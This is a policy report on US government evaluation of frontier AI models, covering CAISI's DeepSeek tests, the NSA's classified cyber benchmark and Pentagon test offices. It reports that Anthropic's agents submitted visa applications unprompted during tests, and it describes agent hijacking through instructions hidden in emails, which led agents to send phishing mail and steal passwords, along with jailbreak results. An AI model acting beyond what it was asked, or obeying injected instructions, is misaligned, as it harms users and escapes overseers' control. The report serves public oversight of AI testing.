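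One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

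The hijacking result matters to any business that builds an agent on DeepSeek. The jailbreak result matters less than the size of the gap suggests, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing. This is also true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model in the same study.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the study. President Trump had told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. Readers could reasonably suspect that the centre was producing the results the administration wanted.

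The next study is good evidence against that suspicion. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 the centre had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. It published the less welcome 2026 result with enough of its method for others to dispute it.

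CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Here are the results for five of the nine, with the combined score.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
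|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

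To get the combined score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6, 199 points ahead, would solve it about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.5, 460 points ahead, about 93%.

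On this scale V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on the public science and mathematics questions, but it fell well behind on tasks that were private or required many steps. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, or train it on the answers by accident, so CAISI's figure is probably more accurate.

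The estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI weighted them equally, although only one of the nine benchmarks covers cybersecurity and only one covers abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did badly on both. Giving more weight to mathematics would produce a smaller lag.

CAISI could do all this on cloud computers, without classified information or scientists with security clearances. None of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model would help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. TRAINS exists largely to do that work, and the public has seen very little of the work.

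### The division of labour in 2024 and 2026

Under Biden's memorandum of October 2024, the centre was to lead unclassified testing, NSA and NNSA were to build classified tests in their own fields, and results were to go back to the centre. NIST described TRAINS as a way of carrying out this plan.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump cancelled the plan. The Commerce Department, NIST and CAISI appear nowhere in the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and the commerce secretary is not among the officials to whom Trump addressed it. (The "Secretary of War" in its text is the defence secretary.)

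| Task | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | Commerce, through the centre | Defence, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA form security partnerships with willing companies |
| Unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities | The centre | No agency assigned |
| Classified tests of cyber capability | NSA | No agency assigned |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly through NNSA | No agency assigned |
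| Sharing test results | All testing agencies report to the centre within 30 days | No such duty |
| Tests of AI that national security agencies want to use | Each agency tests what it plans to use | NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write standard methods |

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described the change as a move from testing through a civilian standards body to testing in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in policy for the security agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published both essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026).

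Horowitz's description fits the agencies' testing of AI for their own use, but Biden had already kept the centre out of that work. Nguyen is right that the centre lost its position, but Trump's 2026 memorandum mostly does not give its old job to anyone else. It is mainly about AI that soldiers and spies will use, which has to be reliable and under their control, whereas Biden's section on testing was about what members of the public might do with a model on sale to them. The 2026 memorandum does provide for joint red-teaming with companies, but the purpose is to help secure their models, including against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A model secured against all such attacks could still help a customer make nerve agents.

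Some of Biden's assignments may continue in secret, since Trump ordered a classified annex to be written within 90 days. The agencies keep their legal powers, and CAISI kept its agreements with developers. But the document that directed TRAINS members to build tests and share results is no longer in force, and NIST last published a count of TRAINS members a month before the change.

In the new memorandum, Trump told security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, a rule that Nguyen and Horowitz connect to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a model after the government had stopped buying it, if its head granted an exception and reported it to the White House.

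### A centre that can only ask

The centre cannot require developers to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. Congress has not made the centre permanent, although Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to do so, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, does have compulsory powers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models on national security grounds for nearly three weeks, until Lutnick lifted the ban. The department had imposed export controls on the company. Chris Fall, then director of CAISI, was behind the talks with Anthropic about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

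That helped end the ban, but it put the centre in an awkward position. Companies that volunteer for testing show the centre their models' weaknesses partly because they expect help in return. If the centre's head also negotiates over bans, their lawyers will want to know where the test results go.

CAISI has no more power over other agencies than over companies. The agencies that lend it experts have their own deadlines and now have less reason to work through it. Trump's separate order of June 2026 directed the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified cyber benchmark but gave CAISI no role. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was a named participant but CAISI was not.

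In exchange, CAISI can still offer its working relations with the developers and its experience in measuring models, and some agencies want both. According to NIST, for example, it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI that agencies are considering. A laboratory that wants an early look at an unreleased model may also find it easier to go through CAISI than to negotiate with five companies. But an agency with its own contracts and contacts, such as NSA, needs that help much less than a biology laboratory does.

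### Changes of director and a new reporting line

A centre that works by persuasion depends a lot on whoever runs it, and CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns took over in April and was gone within a week. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. The government was in open conflict with the company at the time. But most people who know how frontier models behave learned it at a few companies, and a centre that cannot hire from those out of favour with the government will have trouble finding a director who understands the work.

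Fall, his successor, came from government. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at the Office of Naval Research, so he knew two of the departments whose help CAISI needs. He resigned in July after three months. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the centre had no permanent director while it signed agreements with three of the largest AI developers. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since run it alongside his main job.

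In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously and did not publicly identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but its statement mentioned the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced in October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads that body with officials including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Nobody has confirmed that the force is the office in question.

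Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Unlike the head of NIST, a White House official can press NSA or the Energy Department to lend staff, which would fix the weakest part of the arrangement. The same official could also ask the centre to withhold an inconvenient result, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice because the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations by August.

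## The NSA and the classified cyber benchmark

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 did not assign classified tests of cyber capability to any agency, but Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, already covered them. The order directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to offer developers a voluntary way to show the government their strongest models early. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American classified ones, so its staff know far more about real attacks than Commerce Department staff do.

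### What prompted the order

The order names no company, but the events behind it began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in spring 2026. Anthropic held it back from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). No patch exists for such flaws. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected companies through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them repair important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI and others soon had comparable models.

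Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos by mid-April, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had fallen out with Anthropic. British officials had access through the AI Security Institute. That same week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to discuss the government's use of the model. About six weeks later, the order listed Bessent's department first among the agencies that would build the benchmark and named Wiles among the officials they had to consult.

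Some Democrats also wanted the intelligence agencies involved. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

The best-known claim about Mythos came after Trump signed the order. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within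 hours in a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Another official told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One (2026).

The milder account is more believable because it describes an ordinary red-team exercise on the government's own networks. A cyber benchmark must also distinguish a list of suspected flaws from a working way in, which is much more dangerous.

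### From 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed a different version in late May. It would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, and security testers in industries such as finance and healthcare would also have had access. Taking part was voluntary in that version too. Trump postponed the order hours before the signing, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and was worried about losing ground to China.

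The signed order allows up to 30 days. Little else seems to have changed from the draft that Politico published on 22 May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the two texts are nearly identical.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. CyberScoop's sources counted the 90 days back from public release, but the 30 days in the signed order are counted back from the earlier release to a small group of partners. A developer that gave the government 30 days and then gave those partners 60 would still release to the public 90 days after the government got access.

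### Who builds the benchmark and who decides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". They must consult the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director (the White House's coordinator for cybersecurity) and the head of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The department has no other role in the work.

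The process has to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence is: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, "determination" means the choice of threshold, because that is the only thing to be determined in the previous sentence. Most readers take it to mean the decision about each model. Defense One, for example, described the director as responsible for deciding which systems meet the threshold.

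The order is best read as giving him both decisions, since it gives nobody else the power to designate a model. Before deciding, he must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon, but none of them has a veto.

Mingyan Liu objected to this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because no qualified person outside the agencies can catch the director's mistakes. She proposed that the Pentagon appoint assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The assessments would take up some of the 30-day window,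 but the centres could check the benchmark itself before any model arrived, without delaying a release.

### What developers may offer, and when

The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

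The 30 days apply to models that are already covered, so somebody has to test the model before they begin. The order doesn't say who runs that test or how long it may take. A company planning a launch therefore needs to allow 30 days plus an unknown amount of time for testing. Some of its staff will also need security clearances if they are to see any of the benchmark. For that reason, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start preparing for clearances.

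The order's vetting window ends on the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government one of the trusted partners, and the first to receive the models. Many reports get the end point wrong. Finley described vetting models for up to a month "before their public release", and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, used almost the same words.

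Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have it from 2 August. If the window were counted back from public release instead, the government might not see the model until 2 October, a month after the banks. The drafters probably had in mind models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. For such a model, a window tied to public release would never begin.

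Designation can also help people defending networks. Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The government can therefore have reason both to restrict a model and to distribute it to defenders, and the 30 days give it a short head start in working out how to do both. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thought this head start was the real purpose, since nobody expects a test to certify a model as safe.

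### The clause that rules out licensing

Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Defense One called this an explicit prohibition, which is a slight overstatement. The clause stops officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but it does not restrict their powers under other laws.

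Ten days later, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model in July would have remembered the ban. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) suggested that companies were probably complying because resisting would be worse for them.

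The order has no penalty for staying out, but Skadden's lawyers thought a company that did so might do worse in competing for government contracts or lose its chance to become a trusted partner. A developer that takes part also has little protection if something goes wrong, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Any protection would have to come from a separate agreement.

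### What the NSA already had

The NSA had worked on AI for years, mainly to secure it. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then its director, set up the Artificial Intelligence Security Center to bring this work together. The centre aimed to understand threats to AI and help the military, its suppliers and the operators of classified systems use the technology safely, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. The NSA and partner agencies also published guidance for developers and owners of AI systems. A later director praised the centre's results in Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*.

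Protecting a model from attackers and measuring how well it can attack require different tests. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the centre the second job too, but the agency has not published any results.

A former federal official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had had chances to look at earlier models, "but it was really a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Under the new order, the government felt ready to test the model alone.

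This account comes from one anonymous person who had seen the draft and was explaining why the administration wanted it, so it may overstate the contrast. It is plausible, though, because results on hacking tasks depend heavily on the tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it has. If the company makes those choices, the agency learns mostly what the company already knew. With its own benchmark, the agency can give every company's models the same tasks and compare the results. But the engineers who built a model often know how to get more out of it, so testers who refuse all help may underestimate what it can do.

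The agency also needs somewhere to run the models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies were badly short of advanced chips because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable facilities. They ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Long hacking tests on a very large model would therefore compete with analysts' work for the same machines.

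Cyber tests at least suit a short deadline, because a program can score them and testers can run thousands of attempts in a few days. A 30-day window would be of little use for a new trial like the Los Alamos biology trial, and the order does not require one.

### What has happened since the deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but would not describe it or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed companies including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

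Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the companies agreed informally without signing anything.

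Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Nolan's anonymous sources and other press reports. It reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies will carry out the review. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, so one of them could cross the NSA's hacking threshold and still not be covered.

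Officials also asked for versions as close to launch as possible. That makes the test more accurate, because the model will not change much afterwards, but it leaves the developer little time to fix anything the testers find.

During the 30 days, the government is to hold the model in a high-security environment that logs access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the company's own staff, who often use new models for months before release. If she is right, a voluntary review would interrupt a developer's internal work, which few companies would welcome. But the word could also mean government employees. The order requires safeguards against insider risk while the government has the model, and limiting which officials can access it would be an obvious one.

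The reviews began before the framework was in place. Officials worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and De Mooy described a two-week period in which only approved organisations could use it. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework was likely to mirror these evaluations, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

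On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that his agency was talking to the leading developers and wanted access to all their models. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show the programme was fully running.

The best evidence that somebody has used it came a week later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company had submitted Astra, its most powerful model, for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman also said it was important to work with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so the review may have involved CAISI as well as the NSA, or instead of it. He did not say whether Astra had passed the threshold.

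The table shows how little the government had made public by autumn 2026.

| Part of the programme | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | It tests advanced cyber capability. The tasks and scoring are classified. |
| Threshold | Classified. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". |
| Voluntary framework | Complete and unclassified, but unpublished. |
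| Participants | No official list. OpenAI says it submitted Astra. |
| Covered frontier models | No announced designations. |
| Trusted partners | No published list or selection criteria. |
| Results | Neither the government nor the companies have to release them. |

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark and threshold. The White House chose to keep the rest private (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

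On 2 December the NSA urged agencies that run national security systems to strengthen their encryption, citing new findings by AI companies and progress in quantum computing. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a method that quantum computers could use against encryption designed to resist them. In a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to such systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

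The companies had volunteered these findings. A benchmark might have missed them, because its designers must know what a correct answer looks like before they can score one, and nobody had written down the answer to this problem. The NSA has some of the best codebreakers in the world, who could judge a new method, but only if they looked at the model's work rather than its score.

### The Super Intelligence Force

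Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, including the NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists the vice president and the defence secretary as members.

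The public knows the charter mainly through the Wall Street Journal and Politico, which obtained a copy, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The charter covers much more than the NSA's benchmark, including biological threats, water supplies, banking, energy, transport and farming. The group may consider a law requiring AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It must report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Any change to the NSA's role would most likely appear in the section on standards.

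At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted the charter and started the 120-day clock, so the report should reach Trump by 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group also commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks will lead the study. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

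The task force set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee will design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor's deals with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Cairncross is also one of the officials the NSA's director must consult before designating a model, so he is a natural link between the two efforts. Neither Stan's nor CNA's account of the meeting mentions the benchmark.

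Clayton's own priority seems to be incident reporting. Two days after the meeting, he explained why the group was considering mandatory reports by citing a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk (2026).

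The NSA would learn things from such reports that it cannot learn from its benchmark. A hacking test measures what a model can do when asked to attack a system, but Anthropic's agents applied for visas without being asked. However, the government would get the information after the event, and under a voluntary system it would depend on the company to notice and disclose the problem.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that Clayton's group had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Its name is also easy to confuse with that of the Super Intelligence Task Force. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* describes that task force, which the Justice Department created in November to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from misusing American AI. The White House has formally established Clayton's group for only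 120 days, so it may end before the confusion matters.

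## The Pentagon's test offices and red teams

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but most of the Pentagon's other testers work on equipment such as radars, missiles and aircraft. Test and evaluation (T&E) is the military's process for checking that equipment works as intended before and after troops receive it. The Pentagon has been adapting this process to AI for several years and has published a good deal of the resulting guidance and software, so civilian testers can use some of it without a security clearance.

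### From requirement to operational test

A military test starts from a requirement that defines what counts as a pass. For example, before anyone builds the Army a radar to spot small drones, officers write down how small a drone it must detect, from how far away, in what weather and how reliably.

In developmental testing, which comes first, the contractor's engineers and government testers try out the design, find faults and fix them. In operational testing, the government tries the equipment in realistic conditions, usually with the first small batch from the production line. Live-fire tests show how well equipment survives an attack, or how much damage a weapon does. The Pentagon's research and engineering office oversees developmental testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A separate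 office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational and live-fire testing and must approve the operational test plans of every major weapons programme.

A clear requirement lets testers work out how many trials they need. If the radar must detect at least 90% of drones, 29 detections in a row are enough to show this with 95% confidence, because a radar that detected only 90% would detect 29 in a row less than one time in twenty (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Testers also vary the conditions. Three kinds of weather, day or night, two types of drone, and jamming on or off make 24 combinations, and a statistical method called design of experiments helps testers learn about all of them from a limited number of flights.

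Nobody writes a requirement like this for a frontier model, because testers cannot list the conditions of use. The developer sells the model for almost any purpose, and customers find others. Twenty-nine refusals in a row to help with a nerve agent are also much weaker evidence of reliability than 29 drone detections, because a person trying to get round a chatbot's refusals can reword a request fifty times in an afternoon, whereas an enemy adapts to a radar slowly and with some effort.

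Slow development is another problem. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. GAO made 13 recommendations for the military to involve testers earlier and to test in short, repeated cycles, much as software companies do. The Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

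### Operational test rules that exclude generative AI

The main rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued in December 2024. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, for instance to recognise tanks in images. As issued, it did not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so it left out every frontier model. The Pentagon promised to add generative AI and reinforcement learning when its test procedures had matured.

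Some of the manual's procedures would still suit frontier models. The manual divides a project's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, and developers and testers both use the third to check the finished model. Developers never see the fourth set, which has no items in common with the others. It must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs, and testers are supposed to keep adding to it. Keeping this set hidden addresses a weakness of public benchmarks that CAISI encountered with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much better on public questions than on private ones.

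The manual also requires testers to examine the model as part of the whole system, including the people who operate it. They measure how often the model does something unintended, how much work it creates for the operator and whether it gets worse after engineers compress it to fit smaller hardware. A model that scores very well can still be useless to a tired operator. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise warned that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

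The research and engineering office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for testing at earlier stages of development. The office's testers say on their website that methods for AI are "still emerging" and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components (Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*).

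### Toolkits from the Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has done the Pentagon's most relevant public work on chatbots. The Pentagon formed the office in late 2021 by merging several data and AI organisations. In February 2024 the office hired Scale AI to develop a test framework for large language models, with benchmarks for military uses, as CDO Magazine (2024) reported. That May, CDAO (2024) published four test frameworks covering the model, the people working with it, the larger system around it and its performance in real operations.

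In December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a generative AI toolkit, a set of assessments that project leaders can complete before they deploy a chatbot (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). The office also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which publishes open-source software for testing AI.

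A toolkit of this kind works around the missing specification by starting from a particular use. A project leader can write a complete requirement for a tool that summarises maintenance records, including how many errors are acceptable, though nobody can write one for a general-purpose model. The result applies only to that use, so if a different unit gives the same model another job, someone has to assess it again.

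The office lost standing in 2025, when the Pentagon moved it into the research and engineering office. It had previously reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. Many senior people left that year, including, according to DefenseScoop, the former acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the office's AI work. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy chief, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had helped his office work much more quickly.

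In June 2026 CDAO still listed the frameworks and the toolkit among its published resources. By July the office said on its website that it aimed to build an "AI-first" fighting force through "Pace-Setting Projects". It also promised secure and responsible systems, but a test that delays one of these projects will compete with the office's main goal.

### Red-teaming chatbots for military medicine

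In January 2025 CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on chatbots for military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran it with help from the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's medical record systems. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, took part and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One (2025).

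The participants came from the health agency, the armed services and the military's medical university, according to a reprint of the Pentagon's release (OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*). They compared three popular large language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. A crowd of clinicians has an advantage over a small team of security specialists here, because a nurse will notice when a fluent summary leaves out a drug allergy, while an engineer who is good at getting round refusals may not.

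The 800 findings, about four per person, are hard to interpret because the announcement did not give the number of conversations behind them. If one model produced 300 findings in 3,000 conversations and another produced 250 in 1,000, the first would have more findings, but the second would fail two and a half times as often. A total also counts a clumsy phrase the same as a dangerous dose unless someone grades the findings by severity.

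The exercise may be more valuable for the benchmark datasets that the Pentagon expected it to produce, which would be used to judge future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). A benchmark built from failures that clinicians found would be useful to any hospital. A government could not use it to find out whether the same models could help a customer make a poison, because the exercise was about patients.

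### The operational test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and by law must give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or otherwise restricted. Civilian AI testers have no comparable arrangement, and Congress has not made the American testing centre permanent.

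Despite these legal protections, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office on 27 May 2025 to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). He expected to save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of posts restored since then.

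| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The cyber team, probably the most useful to AI testers, has almost recovered. The office's work on AI fared worse. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directorate's head had been a sponsor of Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a study of how to test AI, autonomous systems and products that keep changing after delivery, as a frontier model does when its developer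 updates it every few weeks.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. Staff told GAO they now had more programmes each, some in fields they did not know. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report any case of this.

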